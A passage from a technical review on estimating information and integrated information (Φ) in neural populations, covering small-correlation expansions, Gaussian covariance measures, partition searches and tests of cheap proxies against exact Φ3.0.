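Negative noise correlation partly cancels the noise in the sum of the two neurons' responses, which carries most of the information when the stimulus drives both neurons together. Positive noise correlation adds noise to the sum and removes it from the difference. When this correlation is weak, the information lost from the sum exceeds the information gained from the difference. This agrees with an older "sign rule" that noise correlation is harmful if it has the same sign as stimulus correlation. When the noise correlation is above 0.364, the gain is larger and the rule fails.

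Part of this benefit comes from holding each neuron's noise variance fixed, because a stronger noise correlation then lowers the noise entropy of the pair. Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues repeated the calculation with the noise entropy held constant. Strong noise correlation still helped, but in this example the threshold rises to 0.8.

They also showed one rat retina three different films and calculated the information exactly for pairs of nearby cells. The noise correlations were positive and similar for all three films, but they generally lowered the information about a flickering checkerboard and raised it for randomly moving disks. The stimulus correlations were positive for both of these films. For drifting stripes, the effect depended on whether the stripes drove the two cells together or in opposition. An experimenter therefore cannot tell from the noise correlation alone, or from the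 ordinary pairwise correlation, whether correlated noise raises or lowers the information.

### The small-correlation expansion

Mahuas, Marre and colleagues (2023), in *Small-correlation expansion to quantify information in noisy sensory systems*, derived a formula for the stimulus information of a whole population from firing rates and these two kinds of correlation. They assume that pairwise maximum-entropy models describe both the responses to each stimulus and the responses over the whole film. They do not have to fit the models, because Sessak and Monasson (2008), in *Small-correlation expansions for the inverse Ising problem*, had already shown how to expand such models in powers of the covariances, starting from independent neurons. To second order, the entropy in bits is

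H ≈ Σ_i h(⟨v_i⟩) − (1/(2 ln 2)) Σ_{i<j} r_ij²

The first sum is the entropy of independent neurons with the measured rates. Each correlated pair then lowers it by r²/(2 ln 2) bits, the same amount that a weak connection contributed to the information flux of a Boltzmann machine. Applying the expansion to the total and noise entropies and subtracting gives

I ≈ I₀ − (1/(2 ln 2)) Σ_{i<j} ( r_ij² − ⟨ρ_ij(s)²⟩ )

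where I₀ is the sum of the information that each neuron carries alone, r_ij is the ordinary correlation over the whole film, and ρ_ij(s) is the noise correlation for stimulus s. The r² term is a cost, because neurons that fire together produce less varied responses. The ρ² term is a gain, because correlated noise makes the joint response to a given stimulus more predictable. Noise correlation appears in both terms, since it is part of r_ij, and for this reason it can raise or lower the information. In the two-neuron example, the second-order formula puts the threshold at 0.333, compared with the exact 0.364.

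The first neglected terms are known. For a single pair, the next term in the entropy, which *Adaptive cluster expansion for the inverse Ising problem* (2011) writes out, is

(1 − 2p_i)(1 − 2p_j) r_ij³ / (6 σ_i σ_j) nats

where p_i is the mean activity and σ_i the standard deviation of neuron i. It vanishes at a mean activity of one half and grows as the neurons become quieter. What counts as a small correlation therefore depends on the firing rate, as a comparison with the exact entropy of a pair shows.

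| Mean activity of both neurons | Correlation | Exact drop in entropy (bits) | Second-order estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0659 | 0.0649 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0060 | 0.0072 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0446 | 0.0649 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0035 | 0.0072 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.0193 | 0.0649 |

For neurons that are active in 2% of bins, the estimate is twice the true value at a correlation of only 0.1. (In the information, errors of this kind in the two entropies partly cancel.)

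Mahuas and colleagues give a second formula that removes this particular error by adding up some of the higher terms to infinite order:

I ≈ I₀ + I_pairs + I_G − I_dbl

I_pairs is the exact effect of correlation in each pair, calculated without the rest of the network. I_G is the effect correlations would have if all fluctuations were Gaussian. It is calculated from the determinants of the correlation matrices and includes indirect dependence around loops of three or more neurons. I_dbl removes the overlap between these two terms. The formula is exact for two neurons.

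The loops matter when many neurons are correlated with each other. If all pairs in a group of 12 have a correlation of 0.1, the correlations lower the entropy by 0.48 bits according to the second-order formula, but by 0.30 bits according to the Gaussian determinant. In a densely correlated group of N neurons, the second-order formula is therefore accurate only when the correlations are small compared with 1/N.

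Both formulas reduce the sampling bias because they use far fewer numbers than there are possible responses. The preprint version, *A small-correlation expansion to quantify information in noisy sensory systems* (Mahuas, Marre and colleagues, 2022), gives the remaining bias as about N(N + 1)/(4T) nats for N neurons and T repeats. With ten neurons and 100 repeats, the bias is 0.40 bits, which is still too large to ignore.

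### Checking the error

Mahuas and colleagues tested the formulas on 12 simulated retinal neurons, for which they could compute the exact information by exhaustive simulation. Each neuron responded to a random moving image, its own recent spikes and its neighbours' spikes. These response rules are inconsistent with a pairwise maximum-entropy model, so the simulation tested the assumption of such a model as well as the expansion. They varied the strengths of stimulus correlations and noise correlations independently.

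The resummed formula agreed very closely with the exact values, and the second-order formula gave fair estimates over a wide range of correlations. An older expansion, which assumes very short time bins, was inaccurate even without noise correlations. Mahuas and colleagues plotted the errors but did not state a percentage or the largest correlation at which the formulas are reliable. In subsets of 3 to 12 neurons, the error did not grow sharply with population size. Only neighbouring neurons interacted in this simulation, so it is weak evidence about large groups in which every pair is correlated.

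The expansion has a firmer basis than Demichev's fitted K or the RMS lagged correlation because its coefficients come from a derivation and a researcher can calculate the next term to see whether it is small.

The expansion therefore approximates the information in a pairwise model, but is less reliable as an approximation to the information in real neurons. Even if a pairwise model describes the responses to each stimulus perfectly, mixing the responses to different stimuli generally produces a distribution that is not pairwise. As with average Φ, upper bounds on the separate entropies do not bound their difference. The error from assuming a pairwise model can be measured in simulations and in small groups of recorded cells, but cannot yet be bounded in large groups.

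### From the retina to information rates

Mahuas and colleagues then applied the resummed formula to groups of neighbouring ganglion cells in the rat retina, viewing a random checkerboard. Each cell carried around 10 bits per second, and noise correlations reduced this by about 1 bit per second. They had too little data to calculate the exact information for comparison. They corrected for bias by subtracting the value from shuffled repeats, and warned that other stimuli could give a different result.

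The same formulas work for a single neuron over time if its activity in each time bin is treated as a separate neuron. Using 4-millisecond bins, Mahuas and colleagues found that noise correlations over time added as much as 8 bits per second and nearly doubled the information from some cells. The sign rule suggests one reason, which is that a cell cannot fire again immediately after firing. This makes its noise correlations negative at short delays, while its stimulus correlations stay positive for about 50 milliseconds.

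*Efficient estimation of mutual-information rates from spiking data by maximum-entropy models* (Kühn, Mahuas and Ferrari, 2025) develops this into Moba-MIRA (moment-based mutual-information-rate approximation), a method that estimates how many bits per second a neuron transmits about a changing stimulus. The method uses the full distribution of spike counts within each time bin and assumes that bins depend on each other only through pairwise interactions. It then expands the entropies in the covariances between bins. Since a bin may contain several spikes, the bins can be longer than in the earlier method, which leaves fewer correlations to estimate.

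On simulated data resembling retinal activity, Kühn and colleagues' estimates agreed satisfactorily with the exact information rate when data were plentiful, and had only a limited bias with 60 to 100 repeats. One variant of their method was clearly faster than the standard method, which counts spike patterns directly, and about as precise, while the other was more precise and similarly fast. For rat ganglion cells viewing checkerboards or moving bars, they estimated information rates of about 2 to 20 bits per second, consistent with earlier estimates.

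The pairwise assumption is safer for the noise entropy than for the total entropy. With the stimulus fixed, most of the dependence between bins comes from the pause after each spike, which is close to a pairwise effect. The more precise variant therefore uses the pairwise model only for the noise entropy. It estimates the total entropy by counting patterns directly, because the whole recording supplies data for that count. The faster variant uses the pairwise model for both entropies, and for one retinal cell it produced an impossible negative information rate at very short time bins.

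### Thousands of neurons from firing rates alone

A less demanding method ignores noise correlations. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, measured each neuron's probability of firing for each of 32 stimuli and assumed that, for a given stimulus, the neurons fire independently. They then drew 10,000 random pairs of stimulus and response from this model and averaged log₂[P(response | stimulus)/P(response)] to estimate the model's mutual information without summing over all 2^N responses. With 32 equally likely stimuli, no population can carry more than 5 bits of information about the stimulus.

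| Recording | Neurons recorded | Neurons needed to halve the uncertainty | Neurons needed to come within 1% of 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex, striped patterns | 8,991 | 63 | 613 |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,523 | 71 | 513 |
| Mouse hippocampus, position on a track | 1,485 | 174 | not reached |

The sampling step is well controlled, and its estimates closely followed the exact answer on artificial neurons for which Li and colleagues could derive one. The independence assumption is less reliable. It reproduced the measured covariances well for the striped patterns, less well for natural images and only partly in the hippocampus, and it failed to reproduce the strong correlations among 53 salamander retinal cells. When the assumption fails, the information estimate can be too high or too low, as the two-neuron example shows.

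Even weak noise correlations can matter in a population this large, because averaging over more neurons removes independent noise but not shared noise. If each pair among 613 neurons had a noise correlation of 0.01, the noise variance of their average activity would be about seven times as large as it would be with independent noise.

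## Integrated information from covariances and mean-field theory

Means and pairwise moments leave most of the state probabilities of a large group of on-off neurons undetermined. A Gaussian distribution, however, is fully determined by its means and covariances, and its entropy, mutual information and several versions of integrated information can be calculated exactly from the covariances. Electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up the combined activity of many neurons, and their signals are often close to Gaussian, unlike those of single neurons.

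### From covariances to bits

Let Σ(X) be the covariance matrix of n signals, with their variances on the diagonal. If the signals are Gaussian, their entropy is

H(X) = ½ log₂ det Σ(X) + (n/2) log₂(2πe)

The determinant, det Σ(X), reflects the volume the signals typically range over. For two signals with variances of 1 and a correlation of r, it is 1 − r², so it shrinks as the signals become more strongly correlated. The means do not appear in the formula, because shifting a signal up or down does not change how much it varies. For an on-off neuron, however, the mean activity determines both the variance and the entropy.

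Knowing a second set of signals Y reduces the covariance of X to

Σ(X|Y) = Σ(X) − Σ(X,Y) Σ(Y)⁻¹ Σ(Y,X)

where Σ(X,Y) holds the covariances between the two sets. The mutual information is

I(X;Y) = ½ log₂ [ det Σ(X) / det Σ(X|Y) ]

For two single signals this is simply −½ log₂(1 − r²).

Barrett and Seth applied these formulas to a system's present state and an earlier one. Their measure Φ_E takes five steps:

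1. Estimate all the equal-time and lagged covariances from the recording.
2. Calculate the information that the whole system's present state carries about its earlier state.
3. For a cut into two parts, read each part's covariances off the same tables and calculate the information it carries about its own earlier state.
4. Subtract the two parts' information from that of the whole.
5. Repeat this for every cut and report the loss at the minimum information partition, using the same divisor as average Φ to select it.

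For a hundred signals, about 15,000 variances and covariances are enough for every possible cut.

For signals that are not Gaussian, Barrett and Seth proposed a second measure, Φ_AR. It compares how well a linear formula reconstructs the earlier state from the whole present state with how well it does so from the separate parts. Φ_AR uses the same covariances as Φ_E and equals it when the signals are Gaussian. For other signals, it measures only linear prediction, so it is a proxy for the information.

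Φ_E also differs from the older measure, average Φ, which treats all starting states as equally likely. A voltage without fixed limits has no uniform distribution, so Barrett and Seth used the states the system actually visits. They describe Φ_E as a measure of a process and average Φ as closer to a measure of capacity, meaning what the system could do. In most of their simulations, Φ_E was close to a version of average Φ that they had adapted to continuous signals.

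The divisor in the last step is a problem for continuous signals, because their entropy depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. Expressing a voltage in volts instead of millivolts lowers its entropy by about 10 bits. The mutual information stays the same, since the units cancel in the ratio of determinants, but the divisor changes, which can change the cut that the search selects.

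### Two systems that differ only in their lagged covariances

An example constructed for this report shows which covariances matter. Two nodes update at each time step and receive independent noise with a variance of 1. In the exchange system, each node's next value is 0.5 times the other node's present value, plus noise. In the separate system, it is 0.5 times the node's own present value, plus noise.

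In both systems the long-run variance v of each node satisfies v = 0.25v + 1, so v = 4/3. Once the previous state is known, only the noise variance of 1 remains. The total information between successive states is therefore ½ log₂[(4/3)²] = 0.415 bits.

| | Exchange system | Separate system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each node | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of each node | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Equal-time covariance | 0 | 0 |
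| Lagged covariance of a node with itself | 0 | 0.667 |
| Lagged covariance between nodes | 0.667 | 0 |
| Total information (bits) | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Information within the two parts (bits) | 0 | 0.415 |
| Integrated information (bits) | 0.415 | 0 |

Cutting the separate system in two destroys no information, but cutting the exchange system destroys all of it, because a node's present value there gives no information about its own previous value.

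The two systems differ only in the positions of their lagged covariances. An average over all pairs discards those positions, so the RMS lagged correlation that Metzner and colleagues used for Boltzmann machines is 0.354 in both. A stand-in for integrated information must depend on which correlations cross the cut.

### Searching for the cut

Covariances make the calculation fast for any one cut but do not shorten the search over cuts. Two groups found ways to avoid trying every cut.

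One approach relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. A function of a group of signals is submodular if adding a signal to a small group raises the function's value by at least as much as adding the same signal to a larger group that contains the small one. If the function also has the same value for a group and its complement, Queyranne's algorithm can find its minimum in a number of evaluations that grows only as N³, where N is the number of signals. Hidaka and Oizumi showed in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) that the mutual information between the two sides of a cut meets both conditions.

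Later measures of integrated information are not submodular, so the algorithm might miss their minimum. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, tested how often it does. They used two measures:

- The uncertainty measure is the formula for average Φ, applied to the states that the system actually visits.
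- Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, removes only the influences that cross the cut from one time step to the next, and lets the parts remain correlated at the same moment. For Gaussian signals, it compares the errors of a linear prediction with and without the connections across the cut.

Kitazono and colleagues checked the algorithm's answers against an exhaustive search in simulated systems of 14 nodes. For the uncertainty measure, the algorithm found the correct cut in all 400 systems. For Φ_G, it found the correct cut in every randomly connected system and in 97% of systems made of two unconnected halves. Where it failed, it chose the second- or third-best cut, which gave nearly the right value but separated one node from the rest instead of dividing the system into its two halves. On 100 random sets of 14 electrodes from a monkey's cortex, it made no errors for either measure.

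According to the fitted growth rates, finding the cut for the uncertainty measure in 100 signals would take about 197 seconds, while an exhaustive search would take 1.16 × 10²⁵ seconds. For Φ_G, the same fits imply a search of about 55 hours, because Φ_G has no closed formula and needs a numerical optimisation for each cut.

These results apply to the loss without a divisor, and the divisor destroys submodularity. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, kept the divisor because the undivided loss is often smallest when a single node is separated from the rest, a cut they considered of little biological interest. Their method treats the matrix of equal-time correlations as a network of weighted links and discards links below a threshold. It then finds a cut by spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into two well-separated groups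 of similar size. The method repeats this at many thresholds, calculates the divided Φ_G for each cut and keeps the cut with the lowest value.

| Data | Spectral clustering exact | Queyranne's algorithm exact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated networks of 14 or 16 oscillators | 95 | 3 |
| 112 sets of 14 electrodes, first monkey | 46 | 18 |
| 112 sets of 14 electrodes, second monkey | 67 | 22 |

The poor results for Queyranne's algorithm are consistent with those of Kitazono and colleagues, who minimised the undivided loss. Spectral clustering found the exact cut in only about half of the monkey data sets, but its average error in the divided Φ_G was 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits, apparently because many cuts had almost the same value.

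For larger networks, Toker and Sommer simulated 50 to 300 oscillators and cut each network in half, so that the true minimum of integrated information was zero. On average, the value at the cut found by spectral clustering was within 0.001 of the value at the real cut. The cut it found closely resembled the real one in 39 of 40 networks of 100 nodes, but in only 10 of 40 networks of 300. On recordings from 125 electrodes in each of two monkeys, spectral clustering took only minutes and separated sensory areas at the back of the cortex from association areas at the front. A ten-day random search found nothing better in one monkey. In the other, it found two cuts that were better by 0.0002 bits, but they resembled neither each other nor the cut from spectral clustering.

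Equal-time correlation is therefore quite a good guide to where a low-loss cut lies, but the two-node example shows that it cannot give the amount of integrated information. Using correlation to choose the division might also help with Demichev's coefficient k, which requires a similar search.

Without the divisor, a wrong cut can only make the reported value too high. With it, the error can go either way.

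### Six measures on the same networks

Even with the right cut, the result depends heavily on the measure. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared six measures on linear networks with Gaussian noise. They considered only cuts into equal halves and used no divisor, so the choice of divisor could not affect the comparison.

Their simplest system had two nodes. Each node's next value was 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus noise. They made the noise at the two nodes increasingly similar, as an unseen common input would. The Gaussian formulas give the following values for the two measures that come directly from average Φ.

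| Noise correlation | Equal-time correlation | Total information (bits) | Information-loss measure (bits) | Uncertainty measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.737 | 0.124 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.737 | −0.293 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.737 | −0.645 | 1.243 |

The information-loss measure, Φ_E, becomes negative because the nodes become nearly identical. Each node alone then carries almost all of the 0.737 bits, so subtracting the information in both nodes counts the same information twice. The uncertainty measure adds the equal-time mutual information between the nodes, which grows without limit as the noise becomes identical. Rising correlation alone therefore doesn't show whether "integrated information" has gone up or down.

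The other measures behaved differently again, and some reversed direction when the network changed. The next table shows how the measures changed as noise correlation increased.

| Measure | What it quantifies | Two nodes | Random eight-node networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ_E | Information lost through the cut | Falls below zero | Falls |
| Uncertainty measure | Uncertainty gained through the cut | Rises without limit | Rises |
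| Integrated synergy, ψ | Information available only from the parts jointly | Falls to zero | Falls |
| Decoder-based, Φ* | Loss when a decoder ignores correlations between the parts | Falls to zero | Rises |
| Geometric, Φ_G | Effect of removing influences across the cut | No change | Rises |
| Causal density | Average directed influence between nodes | Falls to zero | Falls |

Integrated synergy also rose slightly in an eight-node network that Barrett and Seth had designed to have high Φ_E, but fell in the random networks. So the sign of the relationship with noise correlation depends on the network as well as the measure.

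*Measuring Integrated Information* also ranked six eight-node wiring patterns with independent noise and the same overall coupling strength. Average equal-time correlation predicted the rankings on the integrated information measures poorly. A one-way ring had the lowest average correlation but ranked first on four of the measures. A fully connected network ranked third in average correlation but last on every measure. The rank correlation between average correlation and Φ_G, calculated from these rankings, is −0.37.

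Total information between successive states did much better, ranking the six networks in the same order as Φ_G and integrated synergy. But all six were connected, and total information can be high without any integration, as it is for the separate system in the two-node example. The rankings also depend on coupling strength. With weaker coupling, the two networks that Barrett and Seth had optimised overtook the ring on Φ_E.

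In a larger sample of random networks, Φ*, Φ_G, integrated synergy and causal density all tended to be highest when the average correlation was intermediate. Each measure can therefore have the same value at a low and a high correlation, so average correlation alone cannot rank such networks by these measures.

### A pairwise version for cultured neurons

Covariances are less suitable for spiking neurons because spiking activity is far from Gaussian. Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, still used only pairs but replaced covariances with counts of state transitions. They grew rat cortical neurons on electrode arrays and stimulated them through 32 electrodes. Two hidden on-off signals in a computer determined the stimulation patterns. Over 27 experiments with 12 cultures, groups of neurons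 came to respond selectively to one hidden signal or the other.

For each pair of electrodes, Mayama and colleagues classified activity as high or low in successive time windows and counted the transitions among the pair's four joint states. From these counts they calculated

Φ_R = I(both past; both present) − I(X past; X present) − I(Y past; Y present) + R

Here R is the smallest of the four mutual informations between one electrode's past and one electrode's present. It compensates for information that the subtraction would count twice. In the two-node example, Φ_R falls from 0.43 to 0.22 to 0.05 bits as the noise becomes more similar, whereas Φ_E becomes negative.

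They then treated the electrodes, sometimes around 900 of them, as a network whose link weights are the Φ_R values. The weight of a cut is the sum of the weights of the links it crosses, and the minimum cut is the one with the smallest weight. Fast algorithms can find the minimum cut of such a network exactly, so the search is no longer an obstacle. They looked for the group of electrodes whose minimum cut has the largest weight, and divided that weight by the number of links to make networks of different sizes comparable.

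This quantity rose early in training and later fell or levelled off. Its rank correlation with Bayesian surprise averaged 0.886. Bayesian surprise is an estimate of how far each stimulus shifted the culture's inferred beliefs about the hidden signals. The correlation with the accuracy of the inference was only 0.378 and varied considerably between experiments.

Mayama and colleagues call their measure a proxy, and they could not test it against exact integrated information, which is infeasible to compute for hundreds of electrodes. A sum over pairs also misses any information that neurons carry only in groups of three or more. The measure's high correlation with Bayesian surprise does not establish that it tracks integrated information. Both quantities come from the same recorded responses, and the diversity of those responses had a correlation of 0.777 with Bayesian surprise, so changes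 in diversity might account for much of the agreement.

### When mean activity is enough

In a very large network where every neuron receives weak input from all the others, the fluctuations in that input average out. Mean-field theory simplifies the calculation by replacing the input with its average, which becomes exact for an infinite network of this kind. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2019) used this in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* to calculate a simplified relative of Φ3.0.

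Their neurons follow the same kind of rule as the Boltzmann machines described earlier. In the simplest case, each of N neurons influences every other with strength J/N. If m is the average output, then

m(next) = tanh(J m(now))

and the fraction of neurons that are on is (1 + m)/2. When J is below 1, activity settles at m = 0, with half the neurons on. Above 1, the network settles into a state with most neurons on or most off. The critical point between the two regimes is J = 1.

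The cut that does the least damage isolates a single neuron and replaces its signals with random noise. For the rest of the network, this weakens J by a fraction 1/N. The average output changes by an amount proportional to 1/N, but the change affects N neurons, so the total effect stays finite:

Φ_MF = ½ J |dm/dJ|

where Φ_MF is the expected number of neurons whose state the cut changes, not a number of bits. Aguilera and Di Paolo describe it as the network's susceptibility to its minimum information partition. Since m = tanh(Jm) in the settled state, the formula becomes

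Φ_MF = ½ J m(1 − m²) / (1 − J(1 − m²))

for positive m. The following values come from solving these equations.

| Coupling J | Neurons on | Φ_MF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.01 | 58.6% | 4.26 |
| 1.1 | 75.1% | 1.16 |
| 1.5 | 92.9% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 97.9% | 0.10 |

Mean activity alone is sufficient here, because m determines J whenever m is not zero, and Φ_MF is zero when m is zero. This meets the strict standard of value matching, but the formula is discontinuous at m = 0. Φ_MF is zero when exactly half the neurons are on and very large when slightly more than half are on, so a small error in measured activity could completely change the result.

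The result also depends on several changes that Aguilera and Di Paolo made to the original theory:

- They considered only the effects of the present state, not its causes.
- They let the network run for many steps and injected fresh noise into the severed connections at every step. With noise only at the start, the network recovers and the measure shrinks as time passes.
- When they measured part of a network, they let the neurons outside it behave normally. Treating those neurons as random noise, as they say the original theory does, moved the peak to a stronger coupling. Freezing their activity made the measure zero at the critical point.
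- They measured the effect of one cut on the whole network and did not build the cause–effect structure that Φ3.0 requires.

Identical connections are also essential, because they make the best cut obvious and let one average describe every neuron. Networks with several uniform regions need one average per region. In a two-region example, an "agent" with internal connections exchanged signals with an "environment" that had no internal connections. Near the critical point, the agent alone had more integration than the combined system when the links between them were weak, and less when the links were strong. The same type of calculation could therefore also indicate where an integrated unit ends.

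*Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory* (Aguilera, 2019) uses the same infinite network as a reference case to test how other choices in the theory's definitions behave around J = 1.

### Peaks near a phase transition

Several researchers have linked integrated information to phase transitions for reasons beyond this one model. *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2019) proposes that criticality may underlie high Φ in conscious brains. Mayama and colleagues derived an approximate formula for a linear Gaussian model, in which integrated information is ½ Σ λ²/(1 − λ²) nats, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the effective coupling matrix. Integrated information therefore grows without limit as an eigenvalue approaches 1, where disturbances stop dying out. They did not test whether their cultures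 were near that point.

Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, calculated Φ3.0 without the mean-field simplifications, so they were limited to networks of five nodes. They generated 159 fully connected networks with random positive weights and simulated each for 2,000 steps at each of 200 temperatures, calculating Φ3.0 for the states it visited. A higher temperature makes a network behave more randomly.

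Their peak is in how much Φ3.0 varies over time, not in Φ3.0 itself. It occurs at a temperature of about 1.8, where the fluctuations in the network's average output also peaked. Φ3.0 could be high at lower temperatures, but it hardly varied there. We would expect the same pattern from almost any quantity that depends on the network's current state. The quantity is constant while a cold network stays in one state, and it begins to vary once the network moves among states that have different values. Five nodes are also too few for a true phase transition, which requires a very large system.

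Averaged over the 159 simulated networks, Φ3.0 declined as the temperature rose, in a similar way to the magnetisation, which is the absolute value of the average output, or how far mean activity is from one half. Mean activity would still be a poor way to rank the networks by Φ3.0, because they differed most in Φ3.0 at low temperatures, where positive connections make almost all the nodes agree in every network and the magnetisation is close to its maximum.

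Aguilera and Di Paolo's measure is zero on the disordered side of the transition, peaks at the transition and declines on the ordered side. In Demichev's eight-neuron chains, by contrast, average Φ rose steadily with activity and had no peak. Demichev's choice of settings could partly explain the difference. Under Demichev's rules, activity in an infinite chain without shortcuts dies out when λ is below about 0.61 and can last forever when λ is above it. Demichev's λ settings jump from 0.3 to 1.0.

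A sharp peak in the gap is unlikely, though. Demichev measured after one time unit, when a neuron's influence has had little time to spread along the chain, whereas the divergence in the infinite network appears only as the number of steps grows. Demichev also averaged over all states, which removes the kind of fluctuation that Popiel and colleagues measured. Running the same chains at closely spaced values of λ and at several later times would show whether a peak develops.

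## Two thousand small networks: cheap measures tested against exact Φ

*Measuring Integrated Information* compared Gaussian measures but left out Φ3.0, which is not defined for continuous signals. Nilsen and colleagues tested stand-ins for Φ3.0 directly, in random networks of on-off neurons small enough for an exact calculation. They reasoned that anyone testing integrated information theory with a stand-in needs to know that it tracks Φ3.0, which can be checked only in small networks. A stand-in has to pass this check, but passing does not guarantee that it will track Φ3.0 in a brain.

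### The networks and the reference value

Each network had three to six neurons. Every connection had a weight of 1 or −1, and a neuron was on at the next step if the weights of its active inputs added up to at least 1. The networks had no noise, outside input or self-connections. Nilsen and colleagues varied the density of connections and the share of inhibitory ones, and excluded duplicate networks that differed only in how their neurons were labeled. This left 2,032 networks: 131 with three neurons, 675 with four, 866 with five and 360 with six.

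Nilsen and colleagues calculated Φ3.0 for the states of each network, each time searching for the subset of neurons with the highest value. Most of the measures they were testing give one number per network, so they compared these with the network's peak Φ3.0, the highest value in any state. In the published review of the paper, Nao Tsuchiya objected that a network with one high value and many low ones would then count as highly integrated. They replied that they meant the peak as a measure of capacity. The choice made little difference, because the peak and the mean over states were closely related (R² = 0.846).

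Some of the measures need a recording, but a network without noise soon settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, so a single run would show little of what it can do. Nilsen and colleagues therefore started each network from every possible state and joined the runs into one record. Each record contained 24,960 on-off values, whatever the network's size. A six-neuron network ran for 65 steps from each of its 64 states, and a three-neuron network ran for 1,040 steps from each of its eight. A three-neuron network must start repeating within eight steps, so nearly all of its record consists of repeated cycles.

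### Shortcuts inside the calculation

Five of the 14 methods keep the definition of Φ3.0 but skip part of the computation. Two of them, "cut one" and "no new concepts", are the software shortcuts from the first section.

| Shortcut | Correlation with peak Φ3.0 | Correlation with Φ3.0 of single states |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| No new concepts | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Drop neurons that cannot contribute, keep the rest as one system | 0.987 | 0.955 |
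| Treat the whole network as the system | 0.977 | 0.936 |
| Estimate the peak from five random states | 0.859 | – |

These are Pearson correlations. In the first two rows, the approximate values also match the exact ones, with a regression slope of 1.00 for "no new concepts" and 1.04 for the peak under "cut one". The "cut one" approximation can only overestimate Φ3.0, while treating the whole network as the system can underestimate it, because a smaller subset may have a higher Φ3.0.

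All five shortcuts still need the full transition probability matrix, and the computation they require still grows exponentially with network size. In a small timing test, the exact calculation took an average of 2.6 hours for a six-neuron network and "cut one" took 15 minutes. But Hosaka (2025), in *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation*, found that "cut one" reduced the time for seven-neuron networks by less than 10% on average. The shortcuts might make it feasible to analyze networks one or two neurons larger.

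### The cheap measures

The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each easily computed measure and peak Φ3.0. It covers 1,981 networks because a computer crash destroyed the data for 51 of the six-neuron ones.

| Measure | What it quantifies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | How many states have at least one predecessor | 0.827 |
| Decoder-based Φ | Information about the past that a decoder loses by ignoring the links between parts | 0.816 |
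| Lempel–Ziv complexity | How many distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in the record | 0.722 |
| Summed variance | How much each neuron's next value varies, added over neurons | 0.718 |
| State entropy | Entropy of the states in the record | 0.711 |
| Stochastic interaction | The formula for average Φ, applied to the states in the record | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | Information that the two sides of a cut share at the same moment | 0.306 |

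The study did not include mean activity or pairwise correlation. Its closest measure to pairwise correlation was mutual information, which also reflects only same-time dependence and had the lowest score.

Nilsen and colleagues also tested the older state-by-state measure from which average Φ derives. Its peak had a rank correlation of 0.838 with peak Φ3.0. The count of reachable states correlated almost as well and took a fraction of a millisecond per six-neuron network, while the older measure took over ten minutes. A measure that reproduced the older one exactly would therefore still track Φ3.0 imperfectly.

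The correlations in the table pool networks of all four sizes, which probably raises some of them. A three-neuron network has at most eight reachable states, and a six-neuron network at most 64. Φ3.0 also grows with size, from a mean of 0.015 for three neurons to 0.386 for six. The number of neurons alone would therefore correlate with Φ3.0 to some extent.

### Summed variance, the closest relative of mean activity

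Reachable states and summed variance come from Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*. Summed variance is

D₂ = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)

where p_i is the probability that neuron i is on at the next step if all present states are equally likely. It is a function of first-order moments alone. The moments are those of a network one step after a uniform start, similar to the mean activity v in Demichev's chains. They can be very different from the activity of a network left to run, which may have fallen silent.

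D₂ is highest when every neuron has p = 0.5, and it is the same at p = 0.25 as at p = 0.75. Mean activity could therefore replace D₂ only among networks whose mean activities are all on the same side of 0.5.

In these threshold networks, *p* depends only on how many excitatory and inhibitory inputs a neuron has. If it has *a* excitatory and *b* inhibitory inputs, *p* is the probability of getting at least *b* + 1 heads in *a* + *b* tosses of a fair coin.

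| Excitatory inputs | Inhibitory inputs | p | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any number | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.969 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Anyone with the wiring diagram can thus calculate D₂ by counting each neuron's inputs, without running a simulation. D₂ doesn't depend on which neurons the inputs come from, although integration depends heavily on this. Such a crude count still reached 0.718, which suggests that much of the ranking in this set of networks was easy.

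### Networks with a Φ3.0 of 0 or 1

Most of the networks had a peak Φ3.0 between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means the network is completely reducible, as any feedforward network is. A value of exactly 1 typically means the most integrated part is a one-way ring, in which each neuron copies the one before it. When Nilsen and colleagues removed the networks with a value of 0 or 1, the rank correlation fell to 0.703 for reachable states, 0.698 for decoder-based Φ and 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. It fell to about 0.55 for summed variance and 0.31 for state entropy, but hardly changed for the shortcuts.

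An example that is not from the study, comparing a six-neuron chain with a six-neuron ring, shows why the removed networks had helped so much. In the chain, the first neuron has no input.

| Network | Reachable states | Summed variance | Peak Φ3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 32 | 1.25 | 0 |
| One-way ring | 64 | 1.5 | 1 |

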